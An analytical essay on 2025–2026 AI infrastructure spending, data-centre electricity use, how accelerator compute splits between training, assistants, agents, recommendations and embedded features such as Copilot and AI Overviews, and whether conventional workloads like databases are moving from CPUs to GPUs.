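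AI infrastructure spending was $82.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025). Servers made up 98% of that, and 91.8% of the server spending went on accelerated machines, according to ICT Business' *AI Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758 Billion by 2029*. The remaining $6.6 billion or so went on CPU-only servers doing AI work, and made up a fifth of all non-accelerated server revenue. AI's share of server sales was therefore about 73% counting all servers bought for AI, and 70% counting only accelerated servers.

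The gap almost disappeared in the first quarter of 2026, when IDC counted $87.6 billion of AI servers and $86.6 billion of accelerated servers in its main series. This is odd, because IDC said in the same release that a growing share of AI demand was going to servers without GPUs, including CPU-only inference clusters that hyperscalers run to save money. Its two figures for accelerated servers, $53.0 billion and $34.6 billion, also add up to the $87.6 billion it gave for all AI servers, which leaves nothing for CPU-only machines. Either IDC labelled the breakdown loosely or it had started counting AI servers by hardware instead of by purpose.

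AI's share, counted by what servers are used for, is probably higher than either figure, because sellers seldom know which CPU servers their customers use for AI. IDC raised its 2026 forecast for non-accelerated servers because agents and inference were adding demand. AI use could therefore be growing even in quarters when the accelerated share is flat.

### Nvidia's revenue and the hyperscalers' budgets

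Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 110% higher in the quarter to 25 October 2026 than a year before, and has grown 25-fold since early 2023. IDC's data show much slower growth for accelerated servers, about 50% in the year to June.

Nvidia's and IDC's figures differ in timing and in what they include. Nvidia records a sale when it ships chips, boards or racks, usually to a manufacturer, and IDC records the finished server when that manufacturer sells it, perhaps a quarter later. When sales are growing fast, that delay alone makes Nvidia's figure look larger than IDC's. Nvidia's figure also includes networking equipment, most of which sits outside the servers. IDC's includes GPUs from Nvidia's competitors and the parts that manufacturers add, such as memory and power supplies.

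Those differences don't quite explain the latest numbers. Nvidia reported total revenue of $96.2 billion for May to July 2026. If data centres brought in 93% of it, as they did in the following quarter, that is about $89 billion, slightly more than IDC's total of $87.4 billion for GPU servers sold from April to June. The chips would then have cost more than the machines they went into. The figures were more plausible in 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $51 billion from August to October and GPU server sales were more than $56 billion from July to September. Networking and the time lag may account for the change. Or IDC may be missing part of the value of rack systems, in which case the accelerated share of server sales is higher than 69% and may still be rising.

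Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets, has also risen among buyers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company reports and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes this as nearly three times the level of two years before, and Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024.

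IDC's October forecast assumes that hyperscalers are spending roughly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, which would put the 2025 total near $365 billion. Applying the third quarter's 84% growth to all of 2025 gives a little under $400 billion. The actual total was probably close to these estimates.

Capital expenditure alone is a poor measure of AI computing. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery, and only $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. At Google, 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres, some of which will last for decades. All four companies also buy CPU servers from the same budget. In the second quarter they spent about $172 billion together, slightly more than IDC's total for worldwide server sales, and a large part of that must have paid for land, buildings and power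 equipment.

In November 2025 Huang said hyperscalers could pay for the first two of his platform shifts from their own cash flow. But a year later the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, had fallen 70% to $62.4 billion over twelve months. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. They can borrow, and Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. However, AI spending now needs either outside money or much higher revenue, so it is less secure than Huang implied.

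### Electricity by type of server

Sales data cover only the new servers companies buy, while electricity use depends on all the servers they have running. Estimates of electricity use by server type are older and rougher than the sales data, because nobody meters most of the world's servers by type.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* in December 2024. The report uses shipment data to estimate how many servers of each type were still in use, then multiplies those numbers by an assumed power draw. It estimates that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total. Accelerated servers used over 40 TWh, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017. That is 23% of the 176 TWh, but the 40 TWh excludes cooling and other overheads,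 which the 176 TWh includes. If overheads add 40% to the electricity that each piece of equipment uses, accelerated servers were responsible for about a third of the 176 TWh.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) estimated that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity. It projected that accelerated servers' use would grow about 30% a year to 2030 and account for almost half of a 530 TWh increase in the total. At that rate their use multiplies by 4.8 in six years, so if "almost half" means 250 TWh, they used around 65 TWh in 2024, or 16% of the total. The agency estimates that servers of all kinds take about 60% of a data centre's electricity, so accelerated ones used roughly a quarter of server electricity in 2024.

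These two estimates are hard to reconcile. If American accelerated servers used over 40 TWh in 2023 and their number grew rapidly in 2024, not much of the agency's 65 TWh is left for the rest of the world. The mismatch most likely comes from the assumed power draw. A server with eight H100 GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, but it uses less when it is waiting for requests or for data from memory, and researchers have to guess how much less.

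The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US power companies fund, estimated in *Powering Intelligence* (2024) that AI applications used a smaller share of data-centre electricity, 10% to 20%. EPRI counted electricity by purpose, but that probably makes too small a difference to explain the gap from the Berkeley laboratory's estimate of one-third. EPRI also gave only a range, at a time when few companies disclosed anything.

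In early 2026, Epoch AI used sales of AI chips to estimate that those sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, networks or cooling. Drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use 88 TWh, and the equipment around the chips could plausibly double that. The method gives close to an upper limit for those chips, because it assumes that customers have installed all of them and run them hard. Still, it suggests that accelerated servers used a good deal more electricity in 2025 than the 65 TWh implied for 2024.

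### Why the electricity share is lower than the sales share

Accelerated servers accounted for about 60% of server spending in 2024 but only about a quarter of server electricity, mostly because older machines were still in use. Google writes off its servers over six years, so a data centre in 2024 still held ordinary servers from 2019, when hardly anyone was buying accelerators for AI.

The sales figures allow a rough estimate of the stock of servers in use, assuming every server stays in use for six years. Spending before 2024 is a guess based on the trends above, at $100 billion a year for ordinary servers and $60 billion in total for accelerated ones. The estimate uses IDC's count by purpose for 2024 and 2025 and its count by hardware for 2026.

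| | Accelerated ($bn) | Ordinary ($bn) | Accelerated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2024 | 149 | 97 | 61% |
| In use at the end of 2024 | 209 | 597 | 26% |
| Bought in January–June 2026 | 201 | 87 | 70% |
| In use in mid-2026 | 720 | 668 | 52% |

Accelerated equipment made up 26% of the server stock in use at the end of 2024, measured by purchase price, which is close to the International Energy Agency's figure of a quarter for its share of server electricity. By the middle of 2026 it made up about half of the stock. Its share of the stock is quickly catching up with its share of sales, mainly because more than 70% of the accelerated equipment now in use was bought since the start of 2025.

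Ordinary servers seem to draw more power per dollar than recent accelerators, so accelerated servers' share of electricity is probably lower than 52%. Huang's estimate of $30 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt works out to 33 watts per $1,000, including cooling. An ordinary server that cost $10,000 and draws 350 watts on average uses about 46 watts per $1,000, with 30% added for cooling. The generation before Blackwell cost less per gigawatt and uses about 44 watts per $1,000. Based on these figures, accelerated servers used around 45% of server electricity in mid-2026. The true share could be 10 percentage points higher or lower, since the power draw of ordinary servers is an assumption and Huang's estimate covers only Nvidia's share of the equipment.

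If accelerated servers keep taking 69% of server spending, their share of the stock will climb for a few more years and then level off at 69%. The stock of ordinary servers would also keep growing, as it has since 2024, when their sales fell short of the assumed $100 billion a year. Its purchase value rose from about $597 billion at the end of 2024 to $668 billion in mid-2026. Higher memory prices account for part of that increase, but companies are also buying more of these machines, according to IDC's unit figures.

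## How much of the new computing serves AI features in existing software?

Accelerators take about 69% of what buyers spend on new servers, but sales figures don't record what the machines do afterwards. Huang's 2023 prediction named the race to put generative AI into products as the cause of the change. If he was right, features such as the "summarise this" button should account for a good part of the work that accelerators do. At least four other uses compete for the same chips:

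- Training and research, which includes the many experiments that come before a finished model as well as the final training run.
- Standalone assistants such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, which people open in order to talk to a model.
- Agents, above all those that write and test software.
- Older machine learning, mainly the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

Embedded AI features are the fifth use. The uses overlap somewhat, and no company publishes its computing broken down this way, so any split has to be estimated from partial figures.

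### Who has the accelerators

The best starting point is Epoch AI's estimates, which measure computing in H100-equivalents. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do, so one newer chip may count as two or three H100s. The estimates count hardware by its arithmetic speed and cover only accelerators.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, by assuming that each year's new capacity held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. As a check, it also divides OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud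 bill for 2025 by rental prices, adjusting for growth during the year, and gets 1.64 million.

The other labs are harder to estimate. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The DeepMind figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

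Together the five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working accelerators totaled about 16 million H100-equivalents at that date if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. So the labs behind the best-known chatbots used between 38% and 51% of the total, and most likely less than half.

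### Research against serving users

AI features in existing software can account only for inference, so research and training have to be excluded. Those made up most of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024. Epoch AI worked from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training computing and $1.8 billion on inference, and booked another $1 billion for research computing whose cost it was spreading over several years. Assuming the cost was spread over two years, the researchers estimated research computing at $2 billion. That brings research and training to $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than final training runs.

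By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing spending roughly evenly between research and serving customers, at about $8 billion each, though Epoch AI used a 40% share for inference in a separate calculation of the company's profits. Anthropic still spent more on research, with about 60% going to research and 40% to customers. Epoch AI based that split on a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and on its own estimate of $2.7 billion for inference, which it derived from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The figures for both training and inference come from projections made in December 2025.

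Inference's share of computing has probably grown since. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its margin can't still be 40%, because serving customers would then have cost $10.2 billion, more than all of that spending. At a 60% margin, serving customers would have cost $6.8 billion, about two-thirds of the spending, and at 80% about a third. Inference now seems more likely than not to take more than half of Anthropic's computing.

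Huang made a similar point in March 2026, when he described an "inference inflection point", with demand moving from training models to running them all the time, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says AI Compute Could Near $1 Trillion by 2027*. In the same speech he linked the growth to agents, a different cause from the one he gave in 2023.

Much of Anthropic's growth seems to come from agents. Epoch AI described demand for leading models in early 2026 as explosive, "particularly for coding and agentic tasks". But not all of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents. Many of its customers are software companies that pay for access to its model, Claude, and build it into their own products. When a customer-records program asks Claude for a summary, the request appears in Anthropic's accounts as model access, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a request made by a programmer's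 agent.

### Ranking posts and advertisements

Older uses of machine learning still take a large share of accelerators. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements in an Instagram feed, now run on large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business. Analysts cited by Epoch AI thought Meta used 50% to 60% of its GPUs for recommendations in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated a little under half for the end of the year, because Meta was by then spending heavily on its new lab. That would be about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, though the estimate has a very wide range.

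Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served cloud customers in 2025. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's research and products took 57% of the other half. That would leave about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for ad ranking, translation, maps, driverless cars and anything else Google does with machine learning.

This rough table for the end of 2025 uses the spending splits above for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's loose figure of one million for DeepMind's research. For Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, it uses a guess that four-fifths of the computing went to research.

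| Use, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research at the five labs | 3.9 | 24% |
| Running the five labs' models for users | 2.2 | 14% |
| Recommendations and other older uses at Google and Meta | 1.6 | 10% |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% |

Embedded features could be in the second row or the fourth, and nobody has published a breakdown of the fourth. It includes smaller developers, companies running freely available models, image and video generators, biology, robotics, ranking at other firms, and some training. If chips take six months to install, the fourth row shrinks to 4.3 million, or 36% of a smaller total.

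The part that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models can be roughly estimated. Microsoft runs them in its own data centres, both for developers who buy access and for its own products, and OpenAI's figure probably excludes that capacity. Epoch AI's high estimate for it was about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, which would be 0.44 million H100-equivalents, or under 3% of the world total. In May, Epoch AI had said it might be as much as half, which would be just over 5%. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, is the best-known embedded AI product. At the end of 2025, its use of OpenAI's models should have fitted within that estimate, with room for many other customers. However, Epoch AI based the estimate partly on OpenAI's revenue, so it may miss some of Copilot's use.

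### How many people have these features, and how many use them

Embedded AI features are now nearly everywhere, but they use relatively little computing. This is partly because "adoption" can mean that a feature is available, even to people who haven't paid for it, that a company has paid for it, even if its staff ignore it, or that people use it regularly. Only regular use takes much computing.

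Only a small minority of Microsoft 365's paid commercial seats include paid access to Copilot, though the number doubled in six months. In January 2026, Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million paid commercial seats, and 15 million of them, or 3.3%, included paid access to Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). The number of Copilot seats reached 20 million in April, according to Devlin's *Microsoft Earnings*. By late July it had passed 30 million, and Microsoft had added seats more than twice as fast as in the previous quarter, according to Law's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (2026). Thirty million is 6.7% of January's 450 million seats.

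The count omits consumer subscriptions and office workers who use Copilot Chat without a Copilot seat, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. So the number of people who use a Microsoft AI feature in a month must be well above 30 million.

Regular use is the hardest to measure. Companies can see a log of Copilot events in Microsoft's compliance software, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) warned that many of those events are automatic, as when Word summarizes a document that someone has merely opened. A rising count suggests rising use, but there is no baseline to compare it with. The automatic events also count when measuring computing, because the model runs whether or not anyone reads the result.

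Revenue is another clue. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year in April, according to Devlin. At Microsoft's 2023 list price of $30 a month, 20 million Copilot seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, about a fifth of that total. The actual share is probably smaller, because large customers usually negotiate discounts. Most of the rest presumably comes from renting out accelerators and selling access to models.

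Google's search engine, by contrast, doesn't leave the choice to the user. For many searches, it puts a written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. Google also offers AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with the search engine. The Decoder reported that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by mid-2026, and the Gemini app reached the same mark the following quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A monthly user may have tried the product only once, so neither number is a good measure of how much people use these products.

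*Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with the strongest growth in search queries in five years and said that AI Mode questions were about three times longer than ordinary ones. The longer questions add very little computing, since a model answering a search may have to read thousands of tokens of web pages. Extra searches add more, because each one needs ordinary search computing and perhaps an AI summary. The AI features therefore increase the older search workload as well as adding a new one.

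AI Mode also blurs the line between an embedded feature and an assistant. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience", and by November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as merging into one product. Someone who asks AI Mode to plan a holiday is doing what they might have done in the Gemini app. AI Mode could therefore be classified as an embedded feature because it is part of Search, or as a chatbot because of how people use it. Moving a billion people from one category to the other would change the answer to this section's question considerably, even though the amount of computing would stay the same.

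Business software has added AI features, as office software has. Salesforce, which makes customer-records programs, sells a product called Agentforce that answers customers' questions and updates records. ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to IT departments, sells a set of generative tools called Now Assist, and Adobe has built its Firefly image models into Photoshop. Most large business programs now offer something similar, so availability is a poor guide to how much the features are used. Vendors prefer to announce signed deals and revenue, which measure paid access. A signed deal may cover ten thousand employees who use the feature daily or a trial that forty people have stopped using. Adobe's case differs because generating a picture or video clip takes much more computing than generating a paragraph, so a few heavy users could need more computing than many people summarising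 emails.

### An upper bound for Copilot

Since nobody publishes how many tokens embedded features use, the next best thing is to make generous assumptions and see how large the answer gets. The monthly total is

$$\text{tokens} = \text{seats} \times \text{calls per day} \times \text{tokens per call} \times \text{working days}$$

Take the 30 million paid Copilot seats and suppose every one of them belongs to an enthusiast who calls the model 20 times each working day, or about once every 24 minutes. Suppose each call uses 10,000 tokens, four times as many as the summary button, because Copilot may read several emails and documents before it answers. With 22 working days in the month, that makes

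$$3\times10^{7} \times 20 \times 10^{4} \times 22 = 1.3\times10^{14}$$

or 132 trillion tokens a month.

Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Copilot's 132 trillion would be 4% of that. This compares the size of two companies' workloads and doesn't show Copilot's share of Microsoft's own total. It also overstates Copilot's relative size, because Google's volume has grown since May.

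The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, which the table varies one or two at a time. The search row assumes 14 billion searches a day, in line with the 5 trillion a year that Google reported in 2025. It also assumes that a third of them produce a fresh summary, using 3,000 tokens each. The one-third share and the token count are guesses.

| Case | Tokens a month | Compared with Google's 3.2 quadrillion |
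|---|---|---|
| 30 million seats, 5 calls a day, 2,500 tokens | 8 trillion | 0.3% |
| 30 million seats, 20 calls a day, 10,000 tokens | 132 trillion | 4% |
| All 450 million seats, 20 calls a day, 10,000 tokens | 1,980 trillion | 62% |
| 30 million seats, one agent task a day, 1 million tokens | 660 trillion | 21% |
| Search summaries, 4.7 billion a day, 3,000 tokens | 420 trillion | 13% |

The first row is probably closer to the average use of a paid seat, since many people with a Copilot licence will use it a few times a day at most. At that level, the feature accounts for very little computing. The third row shows the total if every office worker with a Microsoft subscription used the model all day, and even that is less than what Google alone was processing in May.

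Token counts also overstate how much computing embedded features need. When a model summarizes text, most of the tokens are input, which takes less computing per token than output, and a small model can often do the job. Someone paying for a coding agent usually wants the best model available.

An estimate based on electricity gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that a question with a 10,000-token prompt uses 2.5 watt-hours. At that rate, the 600 million daily calls in the second row would use 1.5 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of about 63 megawatts, or 3% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Because office workers mostly work at the same hours, Microsoft might have to keep three times that much ready.

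### Does this add up to the cause Huang named?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI features in existing software have not been the main driver of new computing so far. Even a generous upper bound on Copilot's computing is small, and Epoch AI's allowance for all of Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models is a few per cent of the world's accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell models directly, have been raising their spending much faster than Copilot could explain. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent the year before. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Those budgets pay for research, assistants and agents. They also cover some embedded features, through software companies that buy access to the models, but those features would have to account for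 a very large hidden share of the spending to be the main driver.

The five labs had less than half of the world's accelerators, so growth in their budgets is an imperfect guide to growth in the total. But their share seems to have been rising. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled.

But the other side has a decent case, which rests more on Google than on Microsoft. According to Rijo, customers sent nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interfaces in the third quarter of 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That implies about 23 billion a minute in the second quarter, or one quadrillion a month, when Google's monthly total was 3.2 quadrillion. So outside developers sent roughly three-tenths of the tokens, and about 2.2 quadrillion a month came from Google's own products and staff.

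The Gemini app can't easily account for all of that. If each of its 950 million monthly users in the second quarter had sent five prompts of 3,000 tokens a day, which is surely too high for most of them, the app would have used about 430 trillion tokens a month. Search summaries might add 420 trillion on the assumptions in the table. That still leaves well over a quadrillion tokens a month. Some of these must come from Google's own engineers using coding agents, and some will come from long reasoning or video, which models also process as tokens. But features that run without anyone asking, in mail, documents, photographs and video, could account for a good part of the remainder. It's hard to say more without figures Google hasn't released.

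Even if search summaries produce a large share of Google's tokens, they may use only a small share of its accelerators. Epoch AI's figure for a typical short question is 0.3 watt-hours. If a search summary needs the same amount, 4.7 billion a day would draw about 58 megawatts on average. Google's working fleet at the end of 2025 was about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or around 3.5 gigawatts at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Search summaries would therefore take under 2% of the fleet's power, though allowing for busy hours might double or triple that. The rest of the fleet serves cloud customers, trains models and ranks advertisements, among other things.

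The count rises a lot if it includes recommendation systems in existing products, as Huang's 2025 version of the claim did. On that definition, existing software at Google and Meta alone accounted for at least a tenth of the world's accelerators at the end of 2025, and the true figure must be higher because other firms also run ranking systems. This seems to be the best evidence so far for his causal story. But it has little to do with features that write summaries, and it depends on counting an Instagram feed as an AI product, which it arguably was long before ChatGPT.

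Agents inside ordinary business software could also make the original claim true. Law reported in July that Microsoft's customers were adopting agents and multi-step workflows faster, and Rijo reported that Google would bring agents to search next. An agent that reconciles a month of invoices in a spreadsheet may call the model dozens of times and process its notes again on each call. The fourth row of the table is based on one such task a day at a million tokens, five times what the enthusiast with 20 ordinary calls would use. At that rate, 30 million seats would use the equivalent of about a fifth of Google's May total, and every seat would have to run five such tasks a day to exceed that total. Copilot would still be a feature in software that existed in 2023, but very little of its computing would be used for summaries.

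## Is conventional software itself moving to accelerators?

AI features don't explain most of the new computing, but Huang could still be right about the other half of his 2023 claim, that existing software will move from CPUs to accelerators. In a March keynote, he said that the CPU used to make every program faster but had "run out of steam", so the only way forward was to accelerate one application at a time (NVIDIA, 2026).

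A payroll program usually runs a little faster on a newer CPU with no changes, but a GPU won't speed it up until somebody writes a GPU version. CPUs are also still improving. AMD's largest server chip had 64 cores in 2019 and 192 in 2024. Extra cores do little to speed up one long calculation, but they help a website handle thousands of separate requests.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

Most programs contain some work that an accelerator can speed up and some that it can't. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the second kind limits the gain. If $p$ is the share of the running time that can be accelerated and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes, then

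$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a report takes ten hours on a CPU server, and a GPU can do 80% of the work 20 times faster. That eight hours of work shrinks to 24 minutes, but the other two hours remain, so the whole job takes 2.4 hours, about 4.2 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast GPU couldn't make the job more than 5 times faster.

The operator then has to compare bills. Yogatama, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Analytical Processing in the GPU Era*, list a large CPU server at Amazon for $7.34 an hour and put an H100 GPU at about $3 an hour in 2025. A server with eight H100s would cost $24 an hour at that rate. The ten-hour report costs $73 on the CPU server, and the GPU bill depends on $p$:

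| Share that can be accelerated 20 times | Speed-up of the whole job | Hours on the GPU server | GPU bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.25 | $126 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 2.4 | $58 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 0.98 | $23 |

The GPU server breaks even when it can accelerate about 73% of the job. In March 2023, when an H100 cost about $8 an hour, the job with 80% accelerated would have cost $154, twice the CPU bill.

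These bills are accurate only if the GPU server has other paying work for the rest of the day. They also leave out the cost of programmers. A company that spends $100,000 a year on the 80% job would save about $21,000 a year by moving it, which wouldn't pay an engineer for long. Conversion therefore makes most sense for very large workloads, but much of the world's computing is in smaller ones. Even at Google, the 50 largest internal users account for only about 60% of running compute, according to Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*. The rest is spread over many smaller programs.

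### Ranking and advertising

The clearest case of existing work moving off CPUs is the software that chooses which advertisements and posts to show people. Meta's system first cuts tens of millions of advertisements down to a few thousand, a step called retrieval, and larger models then rank those that remain. Meta (2024) moved retrieval to Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU. Preparing the model's inputs became over 100 times faster than on CPU-based components, but the whole system handled only a little over three times as many queries a second. Amdahl's law would give that result if preparing the inputs had taken about two-thirds of the original time. The comparison is rough because Meta also switched to a model design that allows 10,000 times the capacity.

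For a newer ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, Meta moved more of the data preparation from CPUs to GPU servers (Meta, 2026). The model has roughly a trillion parameters, and Meta credits it with 3% more conversions (purchases and similar responses to an ad) and 5% more clicks among targeted users. Meta did not say what either project cost.

Meta moved work off its CPUs but used the gain for bigger models. Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. When a company enlarges the job, the part that suits the accelerator usually grows fastest, so the speed-up improves. But the GPUs are then doing work that nobody would have run on CPUs, so it is very hard to say how many CPU servers they replaced.

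Google said in 2016 that it was using its own AI chips in search ranking. In a late-2025 conversation published by Citadel Securities, Huang valued the hyperscalers' whole move from classical machine learning on CPUs to deep learning at "hundreds of billions of dollars". If Meta is typical, much of that sum must be for larger models.

### Large analytical queries

An analytical query computes an answer, such as last year's sales by region, from a large amount of data. The database repeats a few operations over millions of rows, which suits a GPU. GPUs also have faster memory. The one that Yogatama and colleagues chose can read its memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 400 for the CPU server.

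Researchers usually test these systems on TPC-H, a standard set of 22 business queries on invented sales records. Yogatama and colleagues, some of whom work for Nvidia and Oracle, attached a GPU engine to DuckDB, a free database that runs on one machine. With the engine, DuckDB ran the queries seven times as fast as it did without it, on hardware that rents for the same price, so each query would cost about 86% less if the hardware stayed busy.

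In *Accelerating Presto with GPUs*, Bauer, Garcés-Erice and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Nvidia added GPU support to Presto, which spreads a query over many servers. On three terabytes of data, eight GPUs rented from Amazon finished all 22 test queries in 2.2 minutes for 85 cents. Cost multiplied by running time was 6.3 times as high for the best CPU set-up as for the GPUs, and 2.3 times as high on one terabyte.

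That score counts speed twice, because a shorter run also costs less. A customer who needs the answers in 2.2 minutes would pay at least 6.3 times as much on the CPUs tested as on the GPUs. But many business reports can wait ten minutes, and a customer who waits that long might pay as little as $1.18 on CPUs, in which case the GPUs would save only 28%.

Nvidia's figures for its customers are about as good. Huang said in the March keynote that Nestlé could refresh its supply-chain records five times faster at 83% lower cost, and that Snapchat had cut its computing cost by nearly 80%. Nvidia picked these examples to promote its products, and the keynote didn't describe the CPU systems used for comparison.

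There is evidence from outside Nvidia that accelerators can run conventional software faster, but little that they can do so more cheaply. In *The Case for TPU-Accelerated Analytical Query Processing* (2026), 16 of Google's TPU accelerators finished a one-terabyte test in 1.6 seconds, against 81 seconds for DuckDB on a CPU server. The TPUs were 251 times faster on a query that scans a table and adds up one number, but only 5.5 times faster on one that matches text and counts distinct values. If the CPU server cost $7.34 an hour, the TPUs would be cheaper below about $23 per chip-hour, provided the customer had enough queries to fill the hour.

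Production systems probably offer less room for acceleration than these benchmarks suggest. *Profiling Hyperscale Big Data Processing* (Gonzalez, Kolli and colleagues at Google and Berkeley, 2023) measured live traffic on Google's analytical system, BigQuery, and two of its databases, Spanner and Bigtable. Only 18% to 36% of CPU cycles went to the core work of handling data. The rest went to overheads such as compression, networking and the operating system. Even if the core work were infinitely fast, the CPU part of the processing would run only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.

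The team then modelled accelerators for the main overheads as well. The whole system still ran at most 2.0 times faster for Spanner, 2.2 for Bigtable and 1.4 for BigQuery, because queries spend so much time waiting for storage and for other machines. Without that waiting, BigQuery's limit would rise to 8.5. Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce such waiting. On an older eight-GPU server, the one-terabyte test took 828 seconds when their GPUs exchanged data through CPU memory and 93 seconds when they exchanged it directly.

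Large analytical queries can move to GPUs, and some customers should move them, but few have. Bauer and colleagues describe commercial database engines as "largely CPU-bound" after more than a decade of research. In their own system, a query fails if its working data doesn't fit in GPU memory. Voltron Data, which sold a GPU database and reported up to four times the performance of a leading CPU product at equal cost, has closed. IBM has started to run customers' work on the GPU version of Presto, which may be a better sign for adoption.

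GPU prices could slow the move. Both research teams expected older GPUs to become cheaper as AI companies replaced them. But Huang said in March that cloud prices for Ampere, a GPU generation released in 2020, were rising. AI companies are competing for the same chips that would make converting databases economical.

### Video, vector search and simulation

Video compression suits specialized hardware because an encoder repeats the same search across the picture, looking for blocks of pixels that match blocks in nearby frames. Google announced in 2021 that YouTube was using its own chips to compress video. Many companies still compress video on CPUs, where slower software can produce smaller files. Servers with video chips may count as accelerated computing, but video compression isn't an AI workload.

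Vector search finds documents by meaning. A model turns each document into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the search looks for the lists closest to the one for the query. Checking 100 million documents one by one takes 100 billion multiplications, which is easy for a GPU. A CPU can avoid most of them by following an index that links similar documents, so GPUs are mainly worthwhile when there are a great many searches. Nvidia has a vector search library, cuVS, and Huang expects it to become one of the most important platforms in data processing. Much of this would be new demand, because companies often use vector search to find text for a language model to read.

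Scientific simulation moved to accelerators well before generative AI. A weather program applies the same equations to every cell of the atmosphere, and most of the fastest supercomputers now use GPUs for such work. Huang told a Citadel Securities audience that he had promoted Nvidia's programming system to university researchers in seismic processing, molecular dynamics and particle physics. These programs run mostly in laboratories and universities, so they probably accounted for a small part of the trillion dollars of data-centre equipment he described in 2023.

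### Why transactions and web applications stay on CPUs

A transaction database makes small changes that have to be correct, such as moving $50 from one account to another. The program's next step depends on the balance. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPU-Accelerated OLTP* why this branching suits a GPU badly. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, and each group executes one instruction at a time. If 20 payments in a group succeed and 12 fail, the GPU handles the 20 while the 12 wait, and then handles the 12.

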